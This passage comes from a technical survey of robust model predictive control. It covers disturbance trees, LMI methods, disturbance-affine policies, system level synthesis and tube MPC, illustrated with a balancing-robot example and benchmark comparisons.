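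Online, the computer solves one convex problem for the whole tree. If it has a solution, the system stays within its limits over the horizon for every disturbance sequence in W, and with a robust invariant terminal set the guarantee holds at all later times. The solution is as good as the one from dynamic programming. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and it grows faster when gusts act in several directions. With three directions, W is a box with eight corners, and a horizon of ten steps has 8¹⁰ branches, more than a billion. Trees remain practical when there are few branches, and planners for automated cars use them to represent a handful of possible choices by other drivers.

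Since persistent gusts never let the state rest at the target, a cost that adds the distance from upright at each step cannot keep falling. Kerrigan and Maciejowski aim for a target set T instead, and charge nothing for states inside it. Earlier proposals had done this with a cost that jumps at the edge of T, which standard solvers cannot handle. The new stage cost is continuous. For the robot, with T equal to |x| ≤ 0.2 and the terminal law u = −0.7x, it has the form

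ℓ(x, u) = q × max(|x| − 0.2, 0) + r × |u + 0.7x|,

with positive weights q and r. Their theorem says that the state converges to T under every disturbance sequence, from any state for which a suitable policy exists. With this cost, the whole tree problem becomes a single linear program. It still has exponentially many variables, but for small systems an engineer can solve it in advance for all states at once and store the piecewise affine law.

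### Linear matrix inequalities

The 1996 method of Kothare, Balakrishnan and Morari restricts the policy to one linear law, u = Fx, over an infinite horizon, and recomputes F at every step. It assumes a polytopic set of models, symmetric limits and a quadratic cost.

The matrix inequality for F and P from the previous section is hard to solve as it stands, because F and P multiply each other. The remedy is a change of variables. With S proportional to the inverse of P and Y = FS, the product (Aᵢ + BᵢF)S becomes AᵢS + BᵢY, which is linear in the unknowns. Leaving out the cost terms, the requirement for each corner i of the model set reads

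[ S, (AᵢS + BᵢY)ᵀ; AᵢS + BᵢY, S ] ≥ 0,

where "≥ 0" means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. A condition of this type is a *linear matrix inequality*. Solvers for semidefinite programs, a class of convex problems, can handle many of them together. The inequality states that the ellipsoid xᵀS⁻¹x ≤ 1 is invariant under every model in the set. Further inequalities require that the current state lies in the ellipsoid and that states and inputs stay within their limits everywhere inside it.

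Suppose the robot's growth factor is unknown but lies between 1.1 and 1.3, there are no gusts, and the cost counts only the squared lean. At a lean of 1, the motor limit restricts the gain to −1. Each step then shrinks the lean to at most 0.3 of its previous size, so the total cost is at most 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10. At a lean of 0.5, the limit allows a gain of −1.2, which shrinks the lean to at most a tenth of its previous size at each step. Repeating the optimisation at this point therefore lowers the bound on the remaining cost to 0.253, from the 0.275 that results from keeping the gain calculated at the start.

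If the first problem has a solution, the system stays within its limits and converges to the target, even if the model changes at every step. Recursive feasibility is easy to prove because the next state lies inside the old ellipsoid, where the old F and P still work. The size of the problem does not depend on a horizon. But a single linear law must cover the whole future, and it can apply full input only at the edge of the ellipsoid. The original method also does not cover persistent gusts, which make the infinite sum of costs diverge.

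### Inputs that depend on past disturbances

A compromise between one fixed gain and a full tree is to plan a different gain for each step, u(k) = K(k)x(k) + v(k), and to optimise all the K(k) and v(k) together. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Closed-loop Model Predictive Control via System Level Synthesis*, note that the resulting problem is not convex. The robot shows why. The effect of the gust w(0) on the lean three steps later is

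(1.2 + K(1)) × (1.2 + K(2)) × w(0).

Suppose the factor must be at most 0.1. The gains K(1) = −1.2 and K(2) = 0 give a factor of 0, and so do K(1) = 0 and K(2) = −1.2. Their midpoint, K(1) = K(2) = −0.6, gives 0.36, which is too large. A solver that moves gradually from one candidate to another can get stuck between such acceptable choices.

Löfberg in 2003 and Goulart, Kerrigan and Maciejowski in 2006 used a different description of the feedback. The planned inputs depend on past disturbances instead of states:

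u(1) = v(1) + m₁₀w(0)

u(2) = v(2) + m₂₀w(0) + m₂₁w(1).

The controller can work out each past disturbance from measurements, since w(k) = x(k+1) − 1.2x(k) − u(k). Substituting these inputs into the model gives

x(3) = z(3) + (1.44 + 1.2m₁₀ + m₂₀)w(0) + (1.2 + m₂₁)w(1) + w(2).

All the unknowns now enter linearly, with no products between them. In the worst case, each gust has size 0.1 and the sign that does most harm, so the limit on x(3) holds for every disturbance exactly when

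|z(3)| + 0.1 × (|1.44 + 1.2m₁₀ + m₂₀| + |1.2 + m₂₁| + 1) ≤ 1.

This condition is convex, and a linear program can include it. The input limits take the same form. If W is a ball instead of a box, the absolute values become vector lengths and the problem becomes a second-order cone program, which is also convex.

Goulart and colleagues proved that every policy that is affine in the current and past states has an equivalent that is affine in past disturbances, and vice versa. For example, the law u = −0.7x + v corresponds to m₁₀ = −0.7 and m₂₀ = −0.35. The optimiser can often improve on a guessed gain like this. With m₁₀ = m₂₁ = −1.2 and m₂₀ = 0, the effect of each gust disappears one step after the controller first reacts to it. The spread of the lean then stays at 0.1 instead of approaching 0.2, and the reserve of motor power falls from 0.14 to 0.12.

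At a horizon of 20, the robot's tree needs more than a million separate inputs, while the affine policy has 20 planned inputs and 190 gains. As with the tree, if the problem has a solution, the limits hold for every disturbance in W. With a suitable terminal set and cost, the optimisation is also recursively feasible and the closed loop is stable.

*Fast System Level Synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) describes this formulation as "not conservative" because its conditions are necessary and sufficient. That is correct for affine policies. But a law that reacts fully to small gusts and limits its reaction to large ones, to save motor power, is not affine, and a tree can find some plans of this kind where the affine method finds none.

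### System level synthesis

*System level synthesis* goes a step further and treats the after-effects of each disturbance as the unknowns. Let Φx(k, j) be the effect of the disturbance at time j on the state at time k, and Φu(k, j) its effect on the input. For a linear model these must satisfy

Φx(k+1, j) = A Φx(k, j) + B Φu(k, j),

starting from the direct effect of the disturbance itself. The planner chooses the nominal trajectory and all these responses in one optimisation. For the robot under u = −0.7x, a unit gust leaves effects of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on in the lean, and −0.7, −0.35 and so on in the input. The equation checks out at each step, since 1.2 × 1 − 0.7 = 0.5 and 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.25.

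The central theorem, which Chen and colleagues take from earlier work, is that any responses that satisfy the equation come from some linear feedback controller, which can be computed as K = ΦuΦx⁻¹. Conversely, every linear feedback controller produces responses that satisfy the equation. With an exact model, this is the disturbance-affine method written in different variables. It is attractive because the designer can see directly how far each disturbance spreads and can limit that spread.

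The description also helps when the model is wrong. If Φ contains the responses planned with the nominal model and Δ the model error, the real system responds to the disturbances w with

Φ(I − ΔΦ)⁻¹w.

If the robot's true growth factor is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the after-effects of a gust change from 1, 0.5, 0.25 to 1, 0.6, 0.36. Chen and colleagues bound this expression over all errors up to a given size and get an optimisation problem that is nearly as easy to solve as a convex one. The errors may depend on past states, as they would if the model left out a slow motor. In the paper's numerical examples, the method appears less conservative than an established tube method, especially over long horizons.

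It took longer to prove that such a controller stays safe when it replans indefinitely. Sieber, Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems*, provide this proof for polytopic model errors combined with bounded disturbances. An earlier version of the method had guarantees only for tasks with a fixed end, where the horizon shrinks at every step. Their controller collects all the uncertainty at step i into one term,

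η(i) = ΔA x(i) + ΔB u(i) + w(i),

and encloses it in a set whose size and shape are part of the optimisation. A disturbance bound fixed in advance has to allow for the model error at full lean everywhere, while this controller can plan with a smaller set near upright. Sieber and colleagues prove recursive feasibility and input-to-state stability, using a terminal set that the optimiser can also scale.

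All this makes the online problem computationally demanding, so the paper splits it between two processes. A slow process optimises the feedback, the disturbance sets and the terminal set, and stores several results in memory. A fast process combines the stored results and optimises only the nominal trajectory. The robot can then react at the faster rate, while the slow process improves the margins from time to time.

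### How fast the solvers have become

The number of unknowns long kept these methods out of real-time control. In a chain of 25 masses joined by springs, with a motor on each, there are 50 states and 25 inputs. A horizon of 25 steps then has 375,000 feedback gains. With a naive solver, the work per iteration grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Goulart and colleagues reduced this to the third power in 2008, and Leeman and colleagues to the second with an algorithm called fast-SLS. It alternates between two easier problems:

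1. With the safety margins held fixed, find the best nominal trajectory. This is an ordinary quadratic program.
2. Read off from its solution how much each limit costs the plan.
3. Compute new feedback gains that suppress disturbances most strongly in the directions of the costly limits. A standard backward calculation, the Riccati recursion, does this separately for each time at which a disturbance can enter.
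4. Work out the new margins and return to step 1.

On chains of masses, fast-SLS was up to 1,000 times faster than the commercial solvers Gurobi and Mosek. It needed only a few iterations in most of 1,000 random starts with the 25-mass chain. The convergence proof requires small disturbances and a good starting point. But every nominal trajectory along the way satisfies the constraints of the full robust problem, so a controller that runs out of time can stop early with a safe plan.

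Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, moved the calculation to a graphics processor. A Riccati recursion normally works through the horizon one step at a time. Their solver, GPU-SLS, combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, all in parallel, so that a horizon of 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds in each direction. They compared average solve times for a simple car model that has to avoid an obstacle:

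| Horizon (steps) | fast-SLS (ms) | GPU-SLS (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 180 | 15 |
| 100 | 630 | 27 |
| 200 | 2,538 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 189,052 | 796 |

For short horizons the graphics processor brings almost nothing. At 1,000 steps it turns a wait of three minutes into less than a second.

The larger gain is in the size of robot the method can handle. Fang and Chou ran the robust controller on a real four-legged robot with 61 states and 12 inputs, replanning 50 times a second, and the robot walked around an obstacle without leaving its predicted sets. They also controlled a humanoid with 75 states in simulation. A simulated drone subject to disturbances hit an obstacle in 6 of 31 runs under ordinary MPC and in none of 31 under the robust controller. This is good evidence that feedback in the prediction matters, but 31 runs without a collision, if treated as a random sample,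 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

The mathematical guarantee is also narrower for these robots than for the balancing example. Their dynamics are nonlinear, and the solver computes its margins from a linear approximation around the planned trajectory. Fang and Chou do not formally bound the error of that approximation. They note that earlier work shows how to include such a bound, but that doing so makes the controller more conservative. To save time, the real-time version also performs only one round of linearisation and optimisation per control step and relies on the next step to correct the remaining error.

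## Tubes that keep the real system close to the plan

Over a horizon of 20 steps, the disturbance-affine policy for the balancing robot has 210 unknowns, and 190 of them are feedback gains. Tube MPC removes these gains from the unknowns by fixing one feedback law before the controller runs. This law keeps the real system inside a tube around the planned trajectory. The computer then plans as if there were no disturbances, but with limits that leave room for the tube. For the robot, this leaves a quadratic program with 21 unknowns: the 20 planned inputs and the state from which the plan starts.

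The designer saves computation by choosing the feedback and the size of the tube in advance, but a poor choice can rule out plans that a better one would allow.

### Separating the error from the plan

The system is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, with w in W. The plan consists of states z and inputs v that follow the nominal model, z⁺ = Az + Bv. The controller applies

u = v + K(x − z),

which is the planned input plus a correction proportional to the error e = x − z. Subtracting the plan from the real system gives

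e⁺ = Ax + B(v + Ke) + w − (Az + Bv) = (A + BK)e + w.

The planned states and inputs cancel. Whatever the plan is, the error evolves in the same way, so the designer can study it before any plan exists. Let G stand for A + BK. If K makes G stable, old errors die out, and there is a bounded robust invariant set E for the error:

GE ⊕ W ⊆ E.

If the error starts in E, it stays in E for every disturbance sequence, so the real state always lies in {z} ⊕ E, where z is the planned state. The sequence of these sets along the plan forms the tube.

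With K = −0.7, the robot's error follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w, and E is the interval [−0.2, 0.2] from the first section.

### Tightened limits and an ordinary quadratic program

If the real state may be anywhere in {z} ⊕ E, the plan has to keep that much distance from every limit. The correction Ke also uses part of the input. So the plan must respect

z in Z = X ⊖ E and v in V = U ⊖ KE.

This is constraint tightening. For the robot, it gives |z| ≤ 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and |v| ≤ 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. Tightening a limit of the form c·x ≤ d only lowers d by the largest value of c·e for e in E, so the tightened problem has no more limits than the nominal one.

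The plan also needs a terminal set T and a terminal controller κ that meet the same three conditions as in the nominal case, with Z and V in place of X and U. For the robot, κ(z) = −0.7z and T = [−0.8, 0.8] work, since in T the terminal input is at most 0.56 in magnitude and the next planned state at most 0.4. The terminal controller can use a different gain from the tube.

At each measured state x, the computer chooses z(0) and v(0), …, v(N−1) to minimise the usual cost, subject to

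- x − z(0) in E,
- z(i+1) = Az(i) + Bv(i),
- z(i) in Z and v(i) in V for i = 0, …, N−1,
- z(N) in T.

The controller then applies u = v(0) + K(x − z(0)). The disturbance does not appear in this list because the calculation of E already accounts for it. If the sets have flat faces and the cost is quadratic, an ordinary quadratic programming solver is enough. In *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, Raković and Mayne (2005) call the added complexity over MPC without disturbances marginal.

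### The proof

Suppose the optimisation has a solution at the current state x. The following steps show that the real system respects its limits now and that the optimisation has a solution again at the next state, for every w in W.

1. The solution satisfies e = x − z(0) in E, z(0) in Z and v(0) in V.
2. The real state is x = z(0) + e, which lies in Z ⊕ E. By the definition of the set difference, Z ⊕ E is contained in X.
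3. The real input is u = v(0) + Ke, which lies in V ⊕ KE and therefore in U.
4. The next real state x⁺ differs from z(1) by Ge + w. Because E is robust invariant, this difference lies in E for every w in W.
5. Take as a candidate the old plan without its first step. It starts at z(1) and has the inputs v(1), …, v(N−1), κ(z(N)).
6. The candidate's states and inputs up to z(N) respect the tightened limits because they did so in the old plan. The conditions on T take care of the appended input and the new end state.
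7. By step 4, the candidate also satisfies the condition on its starting point, x⁺ − z(1) in E. So it is a permitted solution at x⁺.

Repeating the argument from x⁺ onwards gives robust constraint satisfaction and recursive feasibility at all later times.

In the nominal proof, the candidate failed because a gust moved the measured state away from z(1), where the shifted plan began. Here the shifted plan still begins at z(1), but the real state only has to be near z(1), so the same candidate works for every gust.

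When the robot is at its maximum lean, x = 1, the plan can only start at z(0) = 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.2. To keep z(1) at 0.8 or below, the planned input must be −0.16 or lower, and the correction adds −0.7 × 0.2 = −0.14. The motor therefore receives at most −0.30, and the next lean is at most 0.9 + w, which cannot exceed 1. One step of disturbance required the same input bound in the first example of this kind, so the tube adds no further restriction at this point.

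### How much the gain matters

For a disturbance bound d and a gain K, the robot's tube has half-width d / (1 − |1.2 + K|). The table shows the resulting limits for d = 0.1 and the largest d for which the tightened limits still allow any plan.

| Gain K | Half-width of tube | Limit on planned lean | Limit on planned input | Largest disturbance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
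| −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| −1.0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| −1.5 | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0.786 | 0.47 |

With K = −0.7 and d = 0.5, the tube is as wide as the permitted range, so the plan must stay at zero. For any larger d, the optimisation never has a solution. With K = −1.2, the robot cancels each gust one step after it strikes, and the design works up to d = 5/6, where the corrections use all of the motor's capacity.

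No controller can do better than 5/6. Suppose gusts can be larger than that. Whatever the controller does, the first gust can leave the robot leaning by at least d, say to the right. Even if the motor then pushes left at full power, another gust to the right leads to a lean of 1.2x − 1 + d. Since x is at least d, this exceeds x by at least 1.2d − 1, which is positive. Repeated gusts to the right add at least this amount each time, until the robot passes any limit. (The bound of 0.8 in the first section was for a guarantee from every permitted lean. Between 0.8 and 5/6 the robot is safe only if it starts close enough to upright.)

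So at d = 0.6, the method either proves that the same robot with the same motor is safe or finds no solution, depending on one number the designer chose. Failure to find a solution does not by itself show whether the robot can cope with the gusts. System level synthesis avoids this conservatism by optimising the feedback online, which requires the extra computation described earlier.

The best gain is easy to find here because K = −1.2 gives both the narrowest tube and the smallest reserve of motor power. With two or more states, these aims usually conflict.

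### Where the plan starts

The computer can choose any starting point z(0) for the plan, as long as x − z(0) is in E. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) introduced this idea.

A simpler rule, which Rawlings and colleagues present first, starts each new plan at the old z(1), whatever the real robot's state. Ordinary MPC steers an imaginary, undisturbed robot, and the feedback K keeps the real robot close to it. This is safe by the same proof, but the plan cannot take advantage of a gust that happens to help. Suppose the plan expects a lean of 0.4 and the real lean turns out to be 0.25. The correction is −0.7 × (0.25 − 0.4) = +0.105, so the feedback pushes the robot away from upright to rejoin a worse plan. If the computer may instead choose the start, it can pick any z(0) between 0.05 and 0.45, and 0.05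 normally has the lowest cost.

The shifted plan is still among the options, so the optimal cost falls at each step by at least the stage cost of the planned state, whatever the gust. Once the real lean is within 0.2 of upright, the best plan is to stay at zero. Its cost is zero, and the controller applies u = −0.7x. The set E has taken over the role that the target point plays without disturbances. Mayne, Seron and Raković prove that the distance from x to E shrinks exponentially:

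distance(x(k), E) ≤ c γᵏ × distance(x(0), E), with γ < 1.

The theorem guarantees nothing more within E, and the robot may keep leaning by up to 0.2 under constant gusts. The proof requires a linear model, because otherwise the plan does not cancel out of the error equation.

Starting every plan at the measured state, z(0) = x, seems more natural. With constant tightened limits it fails. A robot at 0.8 may plan to stay there, a gust then moves it to 0.9, and a plan that has to start at 0.9 breaks the limit of 0.8 at once. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, had already found a remedy, which is to let the margins grow along the horizon. At the start of the plan the error is zero. After i steps it lies in

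S(i) = W ⊕ GW ⊕ … ⊕ Gⁱ⁻¹W,

and the plan only needs a margin of that size. With K = −0.7 the limits on the planned lean are 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on, approaching 0.8. Those on the planned input are 1, 0.93, 0.895 and so on, approaching 0.86. Since x = z(0), the correction term is zero and the controller applies v(0) directly. The gain K is at work only in the margins and in the proof.

Ghaemi, Sun and Kolmanovsky (2008) write out that proof line by line in *Less Conservative Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems with Bounded Disturbances*. The new plan has to start at z(1) + w. Its candidate follows the old plan with the feedback K added, so its state at step i differs from the old plan's state at step i+1 by Gⁱw. For a gust of 0.1, these differences are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. The candidate always fits within the tightened constraints because the old plan's margin at step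 i+1 is larger than the margin the new plan needs at step i by exactly GⁱW, which for the robot is also 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. At the end of the horizon, the terminal set has to absorb only the remainder GᴺW, which is about 0.0001 for the robot with a ten-step horizon.

Ghaemi and colleagues also prove that growing margins allow every starting state that a constant tube with a free start allows. In their two-state example, with disturbances up to 0.2, growing margins allow additional starting states. Their own controller replaces online optimisation with the formula for the candidate, which updates the previous plan in a few multiplications but does not search for a plan with a lower objective value.

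### Computing the invariant set

A smaller E leaves more room for the plan. The smallest robust invariant set consists of all the errors that an unlimited past of disturbances can add up to:

W ⊕ GW ⊕ G²W ⊕ G³W ⊕ …

For the robot, the sum is 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2. With several states, each term usually adds new faces to the set, and the sum never ends. Stopping after N terms gives S(N), which is normally a little too small to be invariant. The standard method, from Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, is to scale it up:

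1. Choose N so large that GᴺW fits inside αW for some α below 1.
2. Compute S(N).
3. Set E = S(N) / (1 − α).

To check that GE ⊕ W ⊆ E, we first multiply S(N) by G, which gives GW ⊕ … ⊕ GᴺW. The last term fits inside αW, and αW ⊕ (1 − α)W = W, so adding (1 − α)W to the whole sum gives a set that lies in S(N). Dividing by 1 − α then gives GE ⊕ W ⊆ E. As Houska and colleagues point out, the method can approximate the smallest set as closely as the designer likes, but high accuracy typically needs a large N and a lot of computation.

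Rawlings and colleagues show that the designer can do without a description of E when tightening the limits. For a limit c·x ≤ d, it is enough to know the largest value θ of c·e over S(N) and to replace d by d − θ/(1 − α). If W is a box, θ is a sum of absolute values. They try this on

x⁺ = [1 1; 0 1]x + [0; 1]u + w,

with all limits at 1, disturbances of up to 0.1 in each state, and K = (−0.4, −1.2). With N = 3 the method already gives an α below 1, but the margins are so large that no plan fits. N = 4 is the smallest value that leaves any room. Working out the sums shows what the approximation costs. Four terms give a margin of 0.73 for the first state and six terms give 0.56, while the exact margin is about 0.55. An engineer who stops at four loses a sixth of the permitted range for no reason.

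Another method fixes the number of faces beforehand. Trodden (2015), in *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set*, finds the smallest invariant set with given face directions by solving a single linear program. Although the resulting set is the smallest, the program maximises size, as the robot example shows. With K = −0.7, the largest half-width y that satisfies y ≤ 0.5y + 0.1 is 0.2, at which the tube stays the same size from one step to the next. Without feedback, the condition becomes y ≤ 1.2y + 0.1, which every positive y satisfies. The program is then unbounded, which means that no invariant set with those faces exists.

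### A cart with large disturbances

Raković and Mayne test their controller on a double integrator, the textbook model of a cart whose state is position and velocity:

x⁺ = [1 1; 0 1]x + [1; 1]u + w.

The disturbances reach 0.5 in each state. Position must stay below 1.85, velocity below 2, and the input between −2.4 and 2.4. Relative to these limits, the disturbances are several times larger than the gusts on the robot.

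Instead of a gain K, this method uses a planned response to a single disturbance over the following five steps, by the end of which the disturbance's effect must be gone. A linear program finds the response whose tube is smallest relative to the limits. The resulting feedback is piecewise affine. According to its published coefficients, it cancels a velocity disturbance in one step. After a unit position disturbance, the later position errors are 0.617, 0.233 and 0, and the velocity errors are −0.383, −0.383, −0.233 and 0.

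Adding up the worst cases gives a tube of 0.925 in position and 1.0 in velocity, and the corrections need up to 0.883 units of input. The plan therefore has to keep its position below 0.925 and its velocity below 1.0, exactly half of each original limit, and it can use inputs up to about 1.52. The linear gain K = (−1, −1) removes every disturbance within two steps. Its tube is narrower in position, at 0.5, and equally wide in velocity, but its corrections need up to 1.5 of the 2.4 units of input. That leaves only 0.9 for the plan, so the slower response is better when the cart has far to travel.

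Raković and Mayne use a horizon of 21 steps, start the cart at position 0.5 with a velocity of −8.5, and apply random disturbances. At each step the plan starts at a different point from the real cart, and the real trajectory stays in the tube as it moves to the terminal set. Here the terminal set for the real state is much larger than the tube's cross-section. Earlier designs that had to end within one cross-section of the target accepted fewer starting states.

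### Tubes that change size and shape

Researchers call a tube rigid when every cross-section is a copy of the same set E. The alternatives let the optimiser adjust the cross-section along with the plan.

A *homothetic tube* keeps the shape but scales it. Raković, Kouvaritakis and colleagues (2010), in *Simple Homothetic Tube Model Predictive Control*, use cross-sections {z(i)} ⊕ a(i)S with a fixed basic shape S and treat the scale a(i) as one more unknown per step. In the terminal set, the scale follows

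a⁺ = λa + μ,

where λ measures how far the feedback shrinks S in one step, and μ is the size of W relative to S. For the robot with S = [−0.2, 0.2], both equal 0.5. A plan that starts at the measured state has the scales 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, which reproduces the growing margins of Chisci and colleagues. If the scale is always 1, the tube is rigid, as *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) notes. The optimiser can use anything in between, and it can also shift the centre of the tube away from the nominal trajectory.

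An *elastic tube* lets the optimiser move each face separately. The cross-section is {e : He ≤ y(i)}, where the rows of H give the fixed directions of the faces and y(i) contains one distance for each face. The optimiser needs to know how far the feedback carries each face in one step. Calculating this exactly would make the problem non-convex, so the designer estimates it with a matrix of multipliers computed beforehand. Houska and colleagues explain that the estimate is exact for scaled copies of the original shape but generally too large for others. This overestimate reduces the benefit of letting the tube change shape.

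All these tubes still rely on a feedback law that someone chose in advance. Villanueva, Müller and Houska (2022), in *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC*, dispense with it. Their optimiser chooses the distances of the faces and a separate input for each corner of the cross-section. Between the corners, the controller can mix the inputs, for the same reason that a disturbance tree only has to consider extreme gusts. If p is a corner and u its input, the next cross-section must satisfy

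H(Ap + Bu) + h ≤ y⁺,

where h states how far W reaches in the direction of each face.

This is a convex condition only if the corners depend linearly on y, and in general they do not. For example, a third face, x₁ + x₂ ≤ y₃, can cut off the corner of a square formed by x₁ ≤ y₁ and x₂ ≤ y₂. The cut has two corners, (y₁, y₃ − y₁) and (y₃ − y₂, y₂). If y₃ grows beyond y₁ + y₂, the cut no longer touches the square, and the two formulas give points outside it. Villanueva and colleagues show a three-dimensional body with seven faces on which moving one face from 3 to 2.5 changes the number of corners from nine to ten. They restrict y by linear inequalities, y₃ ≤ y₁ + y₂ in the square example, so that the arrangement of faces and corners, the *configuration*, stays the same. Within one configuration, the conditions are exact.

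For the balancing robot with gusts of up to 0.8, no rigid tube with K = −0.7 exists. The corner method can start with the interval [−0.8, 0.8], assign the input +0.96 at −0.8 and −0.96 at 0.8, and return to the same interval at the next step. These inputs correspond to a gain of −1.2, which did not have to be specified in advance.

Under assumptions that make the methods comparable, Villanueva and colleagues prove that their tubes are never more conservative than rigid or homothetic ones. For systems with two states, they prove the same for elastic tubes. With more states, neither family contains the other, and the evidence for the corner method comes from a few numerical examples. They also construct a system with four states and one input in which the corner method outperforms the disturbance-affine policy. The corner method also handles errors in A and B directly, whereas the other tubes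 first need a gain that works for every model in the set, which can be hard to find.

The optimization problem grows only in proportion to the horizon, but handling the corners of the tube's cross-section takes a lot of computation. The four kinds of tube compare as follows for a machine with ten states and three inputs, when the cross-section is a box.

| Tube | What the optimiser can change | Unknowns per step, besides the plan |
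|---|---|---|
| Rigid | position | 0 |
| Homothetic | position and size | 1 |
| Elastic | position and each of 20 faces | 20 |
| Configuration-constrained | faces, and an input at each of 1,024 corners | 20 + 3,072 |

*Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2025) calls methods that work with corners impractical in high dimensions. It returns to elastic tubes and builds their cross-sections by adding up line segments, so it never has to list the corners. *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection* (2025) keeps the corner method but ties many of the unknowns together, at the extreme leaving little more than a homothetic tube. It includes results for a quadcopter model with ten states, which is a useful size for a flying robot but well short of the 61-state robot that ran with system level synthesis. *Configuration-Constrained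 Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) extends the corner method to a class of nonlinear models.

### A spacecraft on an elliptical orbit

The extra freedom along the horizon makes a measurable difference in a spacecraft application. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026) simulates a spacecraft that approaches another in orbit around Mars and must stay within a safety corridor of ±500 metres. The model matrices A and B change from step to step with the position on the orbit, but they are known in advance.

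Much of the uncertainty comes from the spacecraft's mass, which depends on the remaining propellant. A thrust error of 5% on the largest permitted burn, 5 metres per second, changes the velocity by 0.25 metres per second, which becomes a position error of 50 metres over a 200-second control interval. Iskender includes this error in the disturbance at each step, always assuming a burn of maximum size. This is safe and simple, but it overestimates the error when the engine hardly fires. In total, the margins take up about 14% of the corridor.

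Each plan starts at the measured state, and the margins grow along the horizon. The cross-sections are boxes, with half-widths r that follow

r⁺ = |G|r + r_w,

where |G| is G with all its entries made positive and r_w contains the bounds on the disturbance. This takes almost no computation, but a box can be a very poor fit. In the textbook example with K = (−0.4, −1.2), the true error in the first state never exceeds 0.55, yet |G| has an eigenvalue of 1.35, so the boxes would grow by about a third at every step. Iskender therefore takes the largest absolute value of each matrix entry over a full orbit and checks that the resulting matrix has no eigenvalue of size 1 or more. The boxes then converge.

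Compared with ordinary MPC, the tube controller reduced the average number of corridor violations by more than a factor of ten and used a similar amount of fuel. The comparison with a constant-width tube is more informative because both controllers are robust designs facing the same scenarios. When disturbances reached the limit the design allows for, growing margins reduced violations by a factor of about 3.5. They also reduced by a factor of 3.4 the number of times the optimisation had no solution and a simple linear controller with clipped inputs had to take over.

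In theory, neither of these should happen while the disturbances stay within their bounds, but the simulations ran without the terminal set. Iskender derives an ellipsoidal one, which the study's quadratic programming solver cannot enforce exactly. Without a terminal set, the shifted plan is not guaranteed to extend by one more step, so the tightened problem can run out of solutions even if every disturbance lies in W.

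## Nonlinear systems and models learned from data

The tubes in the previous section rely on a linear model, in which the plan cancels out of the error equation. Most vehicles and robots are nonlinear, so their error depends on the planned trajectory. Many also lack an accurate model, so the designer has to bound this error using an uncertainty set derived from data.

### When the plan stays in the error equation

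Gravity pulls a leaning robot over in proportion to the sine of its lean, which grows more slowly than the lean itself. A cubic term adds this effect to the balancing robot:

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.1x³ + u + w.

With the usual input u = v + K(x − z), the error e = x − z follows

e⁺ = (1.2 + K − 0.1(x² + xz + z²))e + w.

The equation still contains the planned lean z. With K = −0.7, a small error shrinks in one step to half its size when the plan is near upright and to about 0.31 of its size when the planned lean is near 0.8, so no single matrix G describes both cases.

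The crudest remedy is to use a *Lipschitz constant* L. Under the same input, the distance between two states is multiplied by at most L in one step. The tube size s then follows s⁺ = Ls + d, where d bounds the disturbance. For this robot L is 1.2, so the tube grows as fast as the spread in an open-loop prediction. In both cases, this growth occurs because the calculation leaves out the feedback.

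An *incremental Lyapunov function* V(x, z) includes it. An ordinary Lyapunov function measures how far one trajectory is from the target, while V measures the squared distance between two trajectories of the same system. Some feedback that steers x towards z must make this distance shrink by a fixed factor ρ < 1 at each step:

V(x⁺, z⁺) ≤ ρ² V(x, z).

For the robot, V = (x − z)² works with K = −0.7. Within the limits, x² + xz + z² lies between 0 and 3, so the factor in front of e lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The linear result therefore still holds as an inequality, |e⁺| ≤ 0.5|e| + 0.1, whatever the plan is. If the error starts at zero, it never exceeds 0.2.

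With several states, a suitable V is hard to guess. A *contraction metric* reduces the search to pairs of neighbouring states. The designer looks for a matrix M(x), which varies with the state and defines the length of a tiny displacement, and a gain K(x) such that

G(x)ᵀ M(x⁺) G(x) ≤ (1 − r) M(x), with 0 < r < 1,

where G(x) is the closed loop linearised at x. Now draw the shortest path from the planned state to the real one, measuring length with M. One step shortens every small piece of that path by at least the factor √(1 − r), so it shortens the whole path as well. If the model, M and K are all polynomials, existing software can search for M and K by solving linear matrix inequalities. The drawback comes online, because the feedback law requires the shortest path itself, and finding it is another optimisation at every step.

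### One number for the size of the tube

Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, avoid that extra work. Their planner needs no formula for V or the feedback law, as long as both exist. It only needs the rate ρ and, for each limit of the form g(x, u) ≤ 0, a constant c that states how much room the limit loses per unit of tube size. Each plan starts at the measured state, and the computer optimises it subject to

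- s(0) = 0,
- s(k+1) = ρs(k) + w(k),
- w(k) ≥ w̃(z(k), v(k), s(k)),
- g(z(k), v(k)) + c·s(k) ≤ 0 for every limit.

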